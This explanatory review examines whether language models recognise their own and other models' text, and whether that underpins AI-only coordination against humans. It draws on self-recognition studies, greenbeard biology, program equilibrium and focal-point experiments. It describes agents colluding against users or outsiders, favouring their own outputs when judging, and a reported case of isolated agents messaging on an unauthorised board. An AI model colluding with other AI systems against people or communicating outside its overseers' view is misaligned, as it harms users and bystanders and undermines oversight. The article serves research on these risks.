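# Whether AI Models Recognise Themselves and Each Other, and Whether AI-Only Coordination Depends on It

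## What recognition and AI-only coordination mean

A language model becomes an agent when a developer lets it act over several steps, for example by sending messages, using tools or making moves in a game. Agents increasingly deal with other agents as well as with people, often through text alone. Researchers have begun to ask whether agents can tell other agents from people, and what would happen if they could.

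Suppose three players must divide 12 points by exchanging written messages, and any two of them can make a deal that leaves the third with nothing. Two players are AI agents, the third is a human, and nobody says who is who. The agents agree to take six points each. This outcome alone doesn't show that they excluded the human because she was human. Only one of the three possible pairs consists of both agents, so random pairing would exclude her from a third of all two-player deals. Even if she were excluded much more often than that, the reason might only be that the agents reply faster, or that both favour even splits.

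Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, ran a game with nearly these rules. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", although people made every move. In groups with both labels, the players shown as AI earned about 18% less per round. The researchers attributed 71% of this gap to worse terms in the deals these players joined, and a smaller part to exclusion from deals. So a false belief about a counterpart is enough to change how people treat it.

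AI-only coordination means cooperation among AI systems that excludes or harms humans. An AI in-group is a narrower concept, a set of AI systems that treat one another better than they treat humans *because* they are AI. People often assume that neither can arise unless the systems first recognise each other. This assumption has mattered in practice since July 2026, when, according to the evaluation organisation METR, about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged messages on a board that nobody had authorised.

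### Why wording leaves traces of its origin

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, then the software picks one, appends it, and repeats the process. After "I could accept", one model might give "a" a probability of 40% and "that" 5%, while a model with different training might give them 15% and 30%. Nobody would notice this in a single message, but over a few hundred words such differences add up to a consistent pattern of word choice.

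Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, measured how strong the habits are. They collected 11,000 responses from each of five chat models of 2024 and trained a separate classifier to name the source. The classifier identified the source of 97.1% of responses it had not seen, compared with 20% for guessing. It still reached 88.9% after the researchers shuffled the words of every response. Word choice therefore carries much of the signal and word order little. ChatGPT often used "certainly" and "overall", while Claude often used "according to" and "based on". The classifier's accuracy was still 91.4% after another model paraphrased the responses.

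Shared training makes models harder to tell apart. Among four sizes of one model family, Qwen2.5, the classifier's accuracy fell to 59.8%, against 25% for guessing. Sun and colleagues also trained two unrelated base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, and the classifier's accuracy at telling the pair apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, against 50% for guessing. Text in a familiar style may therefore come from a different model trained on the same data. The classifier also learned from 10,000 labelled examples per model, whereas an agent halfway through a negotiation has only a handful of short, unlabelled messages.

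What the agent does have is its own probabilities. Perplexity measures how unexpected a model finds a text. For a text of *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of one in four, the text's perplexity is 4; at one in twenty, it is 20. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity because it consists largely of tokens the model rates as likely. This could make the text look familiar to the model without any notion of a self. But proverbs and stock legal clauses also have low perplexity, so a low score does not reliably show that the model wrote the text.

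Recognition could also rest on signals other than perplexity. In *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), a classifier distinguished model-written from human-written news summaries, even very short ones, by reading a model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes a text. This shows that the model holds information about whether a model or a human wrote the text, but not whether that information affects its answers or its moves in a game.

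### Own text, another model, or an AI and not a human

A model might detect any of three relations: "this is my own text", "this is another model", and "this is an AI and not a human". Experimenters typically test the first by showing a model text from an earlier run in a new conversation, where it has no memory of writing the text. The model can therefore recognise only that a copy of itself would write this way, which is the kind of recognition that matters for coordination among copies.

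A model that correctly recognises a text as its own, or as Claude's, can conclude that an AI wrote it, but correctly ruling out its own authorship doesn't tell it whether the author was a person or another AI. If the agents in the bargaining game could recognise only their own copies, they couldn't tell a rival company's agent from the human. Each would then coordinate only with its copies, excluding most AI systems as well as humans.

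The kind of recognition a test measures depends on the alternatives it offers. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, the summaries came from either the model or a human, so a model could succeed by telling AI prose from human prose, even if it couldn't tell one model from another. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) used no human text. Ten models answered two questions about texts by all ten: whether they had written the text themselves, and which of the ten had. Neither answer shows whether a model can tell AI text from human text. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested only whether models could identify the model family, such as GPT or Llama, so a correct answer doesn't show that a model can tell a copy of itself from an older or smaller model in the same family.

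### Four steps from recognition to coordination

For the two agents to exclude the human because she is human, four conditions must hold. Each agent must be able to tell whether its counterparts are humans or AIs (ability). It must use that ability without being asked (unprompted use). It must then offer the other agent better terms because that agent is an AI (different treatment). And it must expect the other agent to do the same (expectation), because it gains nothing by holding out for a partner who is about to side with the human.

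Evidence for one of these steps is not evidence for the next. Choi and colleagues tested ability with multiple-choice questions, but to test behaviour they told the model who its partner was. In one case a "sender" model explained mathematics problems to a "solver", and naming the solver raised the accuracy of weaker solvers by up to 10%. Neither part required a model to work out, unasked, who it was dealing with and then act on the answer, so the two results together do not prove that models identify their partners and adapt to them.

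Different treatment can also occur without any ability to recognise, as the bargainers who shortchanged "AI" players showed. Social psychologists have studied this as favouritism towards an in-group, a group the person belongs to, over an out-group, one the person does not belong to. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* (Everett, Faber and Crockett, 2015) reviews many experiments in which people favoured their own group, including groups that an experimenter had formed at random.

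Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, repeated the random-group experiment with 64 AI agents. Each agent picked one of 13 ways to split points between two other parties, with the even splits in the middle of the range. When both groups consisted of agents, the choices shifted towards the allocator's own group. When the agents were told that the other group was entirely human, the shift disappeared. This appears to be the reverse of an AI in-group, since the agents favoured their own arbitrary group over other agents but not over humans. Wang and colleagues add that the favouritism could return once agents doubted that the other group was human. Because the prompt told the agents who was in each group, the experiment tested only how they treated the groups, not whether they could recognise other AIs.

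Expectation is the hardest of the four to observe. Everett and colleagues separate preferences (caring more about one's own group) from beliefs (expecting one's own group to return the favour), and most games mix the two. There is some evidence that beliefs explain much of the favouritism people show. *Investigating the Evolution of Ingroup Favoritism Using a Minimal Group Interaction Paradigm* recounts an experiment by Locksley, Ortiz and Hepburn in which favouritism stopped when participants heard that the other group, and not their own, had favoured them in earlier trials. Whether AI agents resemble people in this is an open question. If they do, an agent could recognise another AI and still not favour it, because it expects no favour in return.

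### Two games, and what an outsider adds

Most experiments on cooperation use one of two games or a close variant. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. For example, both might get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), yet two defectors do worse than two cooperators.

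The public goods game creates the same tension in a group. Delaney and Jacobson (2013), in *Those Outsiders*, gave each of four players 20 tokens per round. Each token earns its owner 2 cents if kept, or all four players 1 cent each if put in a common fund. Each player earns 40 cents if everyone keeps all their tokens and 80 if everyone contributes them. But if one player keeps all 20 while the other three contribute all of theirs, that player earns 100 cents and the others earn 60 each.

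In both games as they stand, cooperation benefits everyone present, but it can harm an outsider who is affected and has no move. Delaney and Jacobson added two outsiders to each group and took 3 cents from each of them for every token in the fund. Full contribution then gains the four players 160 cents in total and costs the outsiders 480. The prisoner's dilemma can be changed in the same way. If a bystander loses 5 points whenever both players cooperate, that loss is larger than the pair's joint gain of 4 over mutual defection.

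With no outsiders, people contributed 47% of their tokens. When the outsiders were participants from other groups in the same session, contributions fell to 25%. When the outsiders sat in another room and had no contact with the players, contributions were 43%, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. The difference between near and distant outsiders was no longer statistically significant when Delaney and Jacobson counted only each participant's first game. Concern for outsiders may not be the only reason people give less. *We Are Not Alone* (Engel and Rockenbach, 2009) found that players also contributed less when their contributions benefited bystanders, if the players risked ending up with less than the bystanders had.

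The outsider makes the game more informative about motives. Players who are purely selfish or who care equally about everyone give nothing, so those who give either value their own group above the outsiders or are reciprocating what other members gave. Delaney and Jacobson did nothing to make their players identify with the group, yet the players still paid into a fund that did more harm than good. AI agents that enrich each other at a human outsider's expense might likewise be reciprocating with whoever is in the game. To attribute the behaviour to an AI in-group, an experimenter would also have to run the game with humans among the players and an AI as the outsider.

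### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

Recognition tests can also mislead when a model wrote only a small share of the texts it judges, as in the design of Bai and colleagues. Ten models each wrote 100 of the 1,000 texts, so a model asked "did you write this?" about every text should answer "mine" 100 times and "not mine" 900 times.

Suppose it answers "mine" 150 times and is right in 60 of those cases. Precision is the share of its claims that are correct, 60 of 150, or 40%. Recall is the share of its own texts that it found, 60 of 100, or 60%. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct. The model also answered "not mine" correctly for 810 texts, which makes 870 of 1,000, or 87%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number that is high only when both are:

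$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Here it comes to 48%. The table sets this model beside three that pay no attention to the text.

| How the model answers | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mine" 150 times, 60 of them correct | 87% | 40% | 60% | 48% |
| Always "not mine" | 90% | undefined | 0% | 0% |
| Always "mine" | 10% | 10% | 100% | 18% |
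| "Mine" for a random tenth of the texts | 82% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A model that always denies authorship can score higher on accuracy than one that sometimes recognises its own text. Bai and colleagues found nearly this behaviour in GPT-5, Grok, DeepSeek and Qwen, which hardly ever claimed a text, whereas GLM claimed nearly half of all texts. The researchers therefore also report F1 and treat 10% as its chance level. But a model that claims every text gets an F1 of 18%, so a score in the high teens is not evidence of recognition.

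It is also worth comparing scores with those from a constant answer when models must name the family that wrote a text instead of answering yes or no. On mathematics answers, the GPT models that Choi and colleagues tested identified their own family with an F1 of 0.37, well above their scores for the other families. But a model that always answered "GPT" would score 0.33 if the five families in the test supplied equal numbers of texts.

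## When recognising one's own kind can support exclusive cooperation, in theory

Biologists had to explain selective helping long before anyone built an AI agent. Natural selection should remove a gene that makes its carriers pay to help others, unless the help goes mostly to other carriers. In 1964 William Hamilton put the condition into a formula, which *A gradient green-beard gene in fission yeast* restates. Helping spreads when

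$$rb - c > 0$$

where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the recipient and *r* is how closely the two are related. Relatives usually satisfy the condition because they inherit the same genes. Hamilton noticed that strangers can satisfy it too, if the gene also gives its carriers a conspicuous label.

Richard Dawkins later named this idea after his example of a green beard. *Selfish genetic elements* defines a greenbeard as a gene, or a set of closely linked genes, that causes its carriers to display a label, recognise the label in others and help those who display it. Biologists long thought such genes were unlikely to exist, but have since identified examples in yeast, slime moulds and fire ants.

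An AI in-group would also need an identity cue that AI systems share, the ability to detect it, and a disposition to favour those that show it.

### How accurate recognition must be

Consider an invented population whose members meet in random pairs. Each member of a pair can help the other, at a cost of *c* = 1 to itself and a benefit of *b* = 3 to the partner. A share *q* = 0.5 of the population consists of helpers, who help anyone they take for a fellow helper. The rest are defectors, who never help. A helper correctly recognises another helper with probability *t* and mistakes a defector for a helper with probability *f*. The average payoffs per meeting are

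$$\text{helper: } qt(b-c) - (1-q)fc \qquad\qquad \text{defector: } qfb$$

The helper's first term is the gain from meeting other helpers, and the second is the loss from helping defectors by mistake. Defectors gain only from those mistakes.

If *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, helpers earn 0.85 and defectors 0.15. If *t* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.4, helpers earn 0.40 and defectors 0.60. Recognition in this second population is still better than chance, since helpers judge 60% of their partners correctly, but it is too poor for selective helping to pay. Rearranging the two payoffs gives the threshold. Helpers do better than defectors when

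$$\frac{t}{f} > 1 + \frac{c}{q(b-c)}$$

With half the population helping, the right-hand side is 2, so a helper must be more than twice as likely to help a fellow helper as to help a defector. The ratio is 9 with accurate recognition, which is high enough, and 1.5 with poor recognition, which is too low. The threshold rises as helpers become rarer, and if they make up a tenth of the population, the ratio must exceed 6.

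Hamilton's rule gives the same answer if *r* measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member to be a helper, on a scale from 0 (no more likely) to 1 (certain). In this example, accurate recognition makes *r* 0.8, so *rb* is 2.4, above the cost of 1. Poor recognition makes *r* 0.2, so *rb* is only 0.6, below the cost. If a test found that language models recognise each other slightly more often than chance, it would therefore not show that selective cooperation among them could bring a net benefit.

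### What imitation does to the scheme

If a defector carries the tag, meaning whatever the helpers look for, helpers treat it as one of their own. It then gains *qtb*, which is 1.35 with accurate recognition, compared with 0.85 for a helper. It receives as much help as a helper does and gives none, so it does better than a helper at any level of accuracy. Better recognition of the tag increases what a defector gains by faking it. As such defectors multiply, the tag also becomes a less reliable sign of a helper. Once every defector carries it, *f* equals *t*, the ratio falls to 1, and helpers do worse than defectors however common helpers are.

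*The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* uses the term "falsebeard" for a gene that produces the marker without the altruism. *Green beards in the light of indirect genetic effects* explains that, because of such cheats, biologists assume that a single gene or a very tightly linked set of genes must produce both the marker and the altruism, and they expect green beards to be rare.

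Experiments provide evidence of both helping and cheating in a slime mould whose cells gather to form a stalk topped with spores. The stalk cells die, and only the spores reproduce. Katoh-Kurasawa, Lehmann and Shaulsky (2024), in *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum*, altered the gene for the receptor that detects the other cells' signal. When mixed with normal cells, mutants with an activated receptor ended up in the stalk, and the normal cells produced more spores. Mutants without the receptor gene produced more spores, and the normal cells produced more stalk.

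A tag can sometimes support cooperation even if nothing permanently links it to helping. In *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001) simulated 100 agents, each with a tag (a number between 0 and 1) and a tolerance. An agent helped a partner if their tags differed by no more than its tolerance. Helping lowered the agent's score by 0.1 and raised the partner's by 1. Higher-scoring agents had more offspring, which inherited the tag and tolerance with occasional mutations. Although the tags were random at first, agents helped 73.6% of the time when each had three chances to help per generation.

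This cooperation rose and fell in cycles. Agents with nearly identical tags formed a cluster that soon made up 75–80% of the population. Then a mutant would appear with a tag close to the cluster's and a very low tolerance, so it received plenty of help and gave little. Its descendants displaced the cluster, but because they had all inherited the same tag, they helped each other and the rate of helping recovered. Riolo and colleagues found that the rate stayed below 5% when agents had only one or two chances to help per generation.

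The model's rules also prevented the most damaging kind of cheating. Tolerance could not fall below zero, so agents with identical tags always helped each other. When a rerun let agents refuse even identical partners, the rate of helping fell to about 1.5%. Cooperation can survive this change if mutation produces fewer agents that never help, but it still depends on new tag groups arising as cheats ruin the old ones.

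The agents in these models don't need to reason or to expect anything in return. The simulation also works as a model of learning, in which agents copy the tag and tolerance of those who score higher. With AI agents, users could do the copying by deploying whichever agent performs best.

Imitation does less harm when cheating a fellow signaller earns less than cooperating. Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, studied games with several stable ways to play, some better for everyone than others. Suppose two players earn 4 points each if both choose A and 2 each if both choose B, while a mismatch gives 0 to whoever chose A and 3 to whoever chose B. A population that always plays B is stuck, because a lone A-player earns nothing. Robson's mutant sends a signal that doesn't reduce its payoff, the "secret handshake" of the paper's subtitle. It plays A with others who signal and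 B with everyone else, so it earns 4 with its own kind and still earns 2 against the rest. An impostor who signals and then plays B gets 3 instead of the 4 it would get by playing A. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the impostor would get 5 instead of 3.

The three-player bargaining game is closer to Robson's case. If a human copied the agents' style well enough to be offered six of the 12 points, the agent making the offer would still get the other six. Imitation would therefore stop agents from excluding humans, but it wouldn't reduce the points an agent gets by cooperating.

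### Making the tag and the behaviour the same thing

Software allows a much tighter link between tag and behaviour than genes do. In a program equilibrium, each player submits a program that chooses the move, and each program can read the other. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, trace the concept to a 1988 paper by Howard. In Tennenholtz's (2004) *Program Equilibrium*, both players of a prisoner's dilemma submit the same short program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

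With the payoffs from the previous section, both players then earn 3. If one player submits anything else, the texts no longer match, the other program defects, and the player who switched earns at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. An impostor can't copy the tag and leave out the disposition, because the tag is the entire program, including the instruction to cooperate. Tennenholtz also proved that suitable programs can sustain any achievable outcome, including very unequal ones, that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on that player.

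This scheme requires the programs to be fully visible to each other, and because the comparison is literal, even a renamed variable would cause defection. Full transparency is also awkward for neural networks, since at least one would have to take as input another network at least as large as itself. For these reasons, Oesterheld and colleagues, in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), replaced the other player's program with a single noisy number that measures how different the two players' policies are.

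Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets 0. Each player's policy is a single threshold, and the player cooperates if the difference it observes is no greater than that threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two players' thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player.

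If both thresholds are 1, the gap is zero, the noise never exceeds 1, and both players always cooperate and earn 3. Suppose one player lowers its threshold to 0.9 in order to defect now and then. The gap is now 0.1. That player cooperates only if its noise is at most 0.8, or 80% of the time. But the partner observes the gap as well, and cooperates only if its own noise is at most 0.9, or 90% of the time. In this game the partner's cooperation is worth 3 points to a player and the player's own defection is worth 1, so the player who lowered the threshold earns on average

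$$3 \times 0.9 + 1 \times 0.2 = 2.9$$

which is less than the 3 it gave up. A vague signal of similarity can therefore sustain full cooperation, provided that the signal really does depend on the policies.

Cooperation is possible but may not emerge, because two policies that always defect are also in equilibrium. When the researchers started from random policies and trained each to respond to the other, the pair generally ended up defecting. The policies reached partial cooperation only after the researchers first trained them to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents.

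Language models respond to similarity scores too, often regardless of where the scores come from. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine models a similarity score between 0% and 100% before a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Six always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, with full cooperation starting between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% and not at all at 100%.

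In a further test, Kundu and colleagues told five models that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 largely ignored such scores, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. The equilibrium of Oesterheld and colleagues depends on a credible signal. If models trust any score they receive, a defector could exploit them just by supplying a false one, as an impostor with a green beard could exploit helpers who trust the beard.

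### Whether shared weights tie style to behaviour

Two copies of a language model share their weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine both how the model writes and how it chooses. This resembles a greenbeard gene, which gives its carriers both a recognisable trait and a tendency to help others with that trait. An agent that recognises a copy of itself by its writing style therefore learns something about how that copy is likely to act.

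An agent that recognises another copy of its own model may still not know whether that copy will cooperate, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions. A user can tell one copy to cooperate and another to defect, and both may still write in the same recognisable style. Kundu and colleagues point out that exact copies would need the same base model, numerical precision, surrounding software and prompt. Tennenholtz's program would detect a change to any of these if it could read them, but an agent judging by style might not.

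Other models can also acquire the style, as two base models did when Sun and colleagues trained them on the same ChatGPT dialogues. They did not test whether the models' choices in games also converged. If they did converge, the shared style would still be a useful cue to behaviour. If not, the models would be something like falsebeards, sharing the style but not the behaviour, although nobody intended to cheat.

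Shared weights therefore support cooperation most strongly among copies with similar instructions. They don't support an in-group of all AI systems, because agents from different companies have different weights. Such an in-group would need some other reason why agents that sound like AIs would also tend to treat other AIs well.

### Acting alike without identifying anyone

The mechanisms so far explain how recognition can support exclusive cooperation, but only some kinds of coordination require it. An AI in-group needs some information about who is an AI, because its members treat each other better for being AIs. That information could come from a label, even a false one. Other forms of AI-only coordination can arise without any such information.

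The simplest way for copies to coordinate is to behave alike. Two copies given the same game and the same prompt will tend to make the same move because they perform nearly the same computation, whether or not either has considered who the other is. But that move need not be a good one. In the experiment by Kundu and colleagues, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time when the prompt did not mention similarity. Two copies of such a model would almost always both defect and earn 1 point each.

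An agent that takes the likeness into account might choose differently. According to evidential decision theory, an agent should treat its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will choose. Causal decision theory counts only what the choice brings about, so it recommends defecting even against an exact copy. Philosophers disagree about which is right. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose two players are set to cooperate and one considers defecting. If it thinks the other would switch along with it with probability *s*, it expects from defecting

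$$s \times 1 + (1-s) \times 5 = 5 - 4s$$

Cooperating yields 3, so defecting has no advantage once *s* reaches one half. Kundu and colleagues base an equilibrium concept on this reasoning and find the same threshold for their prisoner's dilemma.

The agent can reason this way without identifying its counterpart. It may assume that 60% of the players it could meet are copies that will choose as it does. If the other 40% always defect, cooperating earns it 1.8 on average and defecting earns 1. If they always cooperate, cooperating earns it 3 and defecting earns 2.6. Cooperation is better either way, so a general belief about the population is enough to justify it. This reasoning depends on the players making the same choice rather than on a shared identity. Kundu and colleagues mention an experiment by Za, Panos and Cuheln in which cooperation followed the expectation that the other player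 would reason alike, rather than its being the same model.

Cooperation of this kind becomes exclusive when it harms an outsider. Within a two-player game it is not exclusive, since a human counterpart would also benefit. Suppose four copies play Delaney and Jacobson's public goods game, in which contributions cost two outsiders more than the players gain. If each copy maximises only its own earnings and predicts that the others will do as it does, it will contribute everything, because each earns twice as much when everyone contributes as when nobody does. This does not require hostility towards the outsiders, or even information that they are human. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may collude against users or third parties in this way.

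### Settling on the same obvious choice

Two players who must match each other's choices without talking can succeed if one option stands out to both. The economist Thomas Schelling called such options focal points. People asked to pick the same number as a partner, between 1 and 100, often choose 1, 50 or 100. Each player has to guess what will seem obvious to the other, but doesn't have to work out who the other is.

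In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models the questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question listed a few options, such as five times of the week, and the models answered under three instructions. "Pick" asked for a choice and said that earnings depended only on the model's own decision. "Guess" asked what another language model had chosen, and "coordinate" rewarded the model for matching another language model's choice. The agreement score is the probability that two randomly chosen answers match, multiplied by the number of options. Random choice scores about 1, and full agreement on a question with five options scores 5.

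The results under "pick" matter most here because that instruction gave the models no reason to think about a counterpart. The table compares people with two families of open-weight models. Each model score pools repeated answers from the large models in one family.

| Agreement under "pick" | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam questions | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Nottingham questions | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |

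People answering for themselves agreed only slightly more often than chance, since their tastes differ. The models agreed far more often, even though they weren't asked to. Aharon and colleagues found less agreement when they mixed models from different families than within one family, so this route also favours similar models over AI systems in general.

Telling the models about a partner could even reduce their agreement. One question offered champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing as a prize. The models' agreement score was 2.80 under "pick", 2.71 under "coordinate" and 1.89 under "guess". People's agreement rose from 1.46 under "pick" to 4.33 under "coordinate", as most of them settled on money. Asking the open-weight model GPT-oss to reason longer did not help either. It often produced an elaborate argument and then took the first option on the list.

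Models and people sometimes find different options obvious, which could leave a human out when they all try to coordinate. When the options were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people trying to match each other mostly chose Florida, while models tended to choose whichever place came first. If two agents and a human saw this list with Colorado at the top, and those whose answers matched shared a prize, the agents could both answer Colorado while the human answered Florida and got nothing. In a negotiation, agents that favour the same style of proposal could exclude a human in the same way.

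Players share the prize here because of the option they choose, not because they are AIs. A human who also chose the first option would share it with the agents, and an AI trained to choose as people do would get nothing if it played in the human's place. An observer who saw only the payoffs might still mistake this for an AI in-group.

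## Tests of whether models recognise their own text

Copies of the same model have, in theory, the strongest reason to cooperate only with each other, but they can do so only if they notice that a message came from a copy. Researchers have therefore asked models to identify their own text. In some studies models were right more than 70% of the time, and in others they did no better than guessing. Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tests.

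### Picking one's own text out of a pair

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 chat model summarise news articles that already had human-written summaries. Each model then saw two summaries of the same article, its own and one by a human or another model, and had to say which one it had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The two weaker models also beat guessing, but Llama 2 could tell its summaries only from human ones, not from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so it may only have been telling AI prose from human prose.

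The order of the two summaries strongly affected the answers. When the researchers swapped them, GPT-4 reversed its choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%, averaged over this question and a similar one about quality. To cancel this out, Panickssery and colleagues asked every question in both orders and averaged the probability that the model gave to its own text. A model can still score above 50% this way even if it always chooses the summary in the same position. For example, if it gave its own summary a probability of 95% when it came first and 10% when it came second, its average would be 52.5%, although it chose the first summary both times.

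A model can also pass a self-recognition test by choosing the text it considers better. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024), Davidson and colleagues asked models to write questions whose answers would let them recognise themselves. When the models then had to find their own answer among several, they tended to pick the one they considered best, whoever had written it. A strong model that does this will often pick its own answer and appear to recognise itself, while a weak one will pick a stronger model's answer as its own.

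This habit could explain part of the results with news summaries. Human raters preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's and GPT-3.5's to Llama 2's, and the weaker models were worst at telling their own summaries from a stronger model's. However, GPT-4 was no better at telling its own summaries from Llama 2's than from GPT-3.5's, which doesn't fit this explanation because the raters saw a larger difference in quality between GPT-4's summaries and Llama 2's.

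Models can learn to recognise their own text from few examples. After Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on labelled pairs of summaries from 500 articles, both models identified their own summaries with over 90% accuracy. The summaries therefore contained enough information to identify their author. Before this training, the models seem to have lacked information about which features were their own.

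The better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more strongly it rated them above others, though researchers dispute what causes this self-preference. Models that Panickssery and colleagues had trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, followed the same trend. When the team swapped the author names on a pair of summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the one with its own name, but only on one of the two sets of articles. The swap made no clear difference on the other set or for Llama 2.

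### Claiming a single text

An agent that receives a message usually has no second text to compare it with. When Panickssery and colleagues showed the models one summary at a time and asked whether they had written it, only GPT-4 could still tell authors apart, but it almost always answered no. Its average probability for "yes" was below 20% for every source, including itself, while the other two models averaged above 70% for every source.

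GPT-4 could deny writing nearly every text and still score well, because the score compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" for different texts. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 4% for its own text and 1% for someone else's. It would answer "no" to both, but the researchers would divide 4 by the sum of 4 and 1 and record a recognition score of 80%.

Bai and colleagues scored the models' actual answers, which is one reason their results look much worse. No model exceeded the 90% accuracy it could have reached by always denying authorship. Average accuracy was 82.1% on texts of about 100 words, and no model reached an F1 of 30%.

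The models did no better when they had to choose the author from a list of all ten. They were right 10% to 11% of the time, about what guessing would give. For the shorter texts, they chose a GPT or Claude model in 94.0% of cases, although these models had written only 40% of the texts. Only four or five of the ten models ever named themselves. GPT-4.1 always identified itself as the author of its own texts, but the models chose GPT-4.1 far too often whoever the author was, so its correct answers look more like a default than recognition.

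The reasoning that some models wrote out before answering suggests two explanations. Models may be reluctant to claim a text without being certain they wrote it, which led GPT-5 to lean towards "no" in one case. A model may also not know its own name. In another case, GPT-5 ruled out "GPT-5" as an author because it believed OpenAI had not released such a model. Developers train a model before releasing it, so its training data may hardly mention it. A model could therefore find a text familiar and still give the wrong name.

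The texts may have contained identifying features even though the models scored poorly at naming the author. The classifier that Sun and colleagues trained found such features in text by other models, but it learned from labelled examples. The models that Bai and colleagues tested had to rely on whatever information they already had about each other's style.

### Human alternatives and text length

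Tests are easier to pass when the alternative text is human-written, as it was in the self-recognition part of a recent benchmark. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model continued a short extract from an existing text. The researchers then paired its continuation with the original human one and called the two authors "Entity 1" and "Entity 2". In some questions, the model had to say which entity it was. In others, it saw a new pair of texts and had to say which entity had written which. A model can answer the second kind by matching styles, without knowing that either entity is itself.

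Guessing scores 50% on this task. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that scored above 50% on all 15 abilities in the benchmark, including self-recognition. On most abilities, the average model got between 22% and 46% of the way from guessing to a perfect score, which on the self-recognition task would mean 61% to 73% correct. Three people who took a pilot version of the test answered every self-recognition question correctly. All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the models of autumn 2026.

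A model can also use length to recognise its own text. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct*, tested a small chat model on pairs of texts from four collections. The model could tell its own text from human text in all four, and from other models' text in three. But its texts were usually longer than the alternatives, and it used this as a cue. When the researchers cut all texts to the same length, the model mostly lost the ability to tell its own text from that of other chat models. It could still tell its own text from human text, though generally less well.

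Length can be a valid cue for a model that identifies long answers as its own, since its answers may in fact tend to be long. But the cue is unreliable, because texts by different authors can be the same length. In the bargaining game, an agent that relied on length could not tell an agent's offer from a human's if both were a single line.

Bai and colleagues found that models were worse at recognising their own text when the texts were longer, even though longer texts contain more stylistic evidence. Average accuracy fell to 72.3% when the texts were about 500 words long. One model scored 11.4%, close to the 10% it would have got by claiming every text. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "yes" to most of the longer texts, though it had not done so with the shorter ones. The extra length seems to have changed how readily some models claimed a text without making them better at telling whose it was.

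Models were also less accurate on longer texts in a test where only part of the text was foreign. *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text* (Zhu, Bassman and colleagues, 2025) used six models and 36,000 stories. One model wrote a story, a second model (sometimes the same one) changed a passage, and the first then had to find the change. The models did better than chance, but how much better depended on the pair of models. One model might easily spot a second model's edits while the second struggled to spot the first's. The models found changes near the beginning or end of a story hardest to detect.

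Part of the decline is expected, since a longer story has more places where the change could be. A model could also succeed at this task without recognising its own writing, because a careful reader can often spot a clumsy insertion in anyone's story when the tone shifts or a detail no longer fits. To separate this skill from self-recognition, an experimenter could ask a third model to find the same change. If the third model did just as well, then writing the rest of the story gave the author no advantage.

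### What a model learns from being trained as an assistant

Developers first train a base model to predict text of every kind, then train it further to answer users as an assistant, a stage known as post-training. Ackerman and Panickssery compared a base model, Llama 3 8B, with the chat model made from it. They showed each model one text at a time and measured how often it gave a higher probability to "yes, I wrote this" for its own text than for a human's. Guessing would score 50%.

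| Texts | Chat model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| One-sentence summaries of BBC articles | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Answers about Wikipedia articles | 52.3% | 49.5% |
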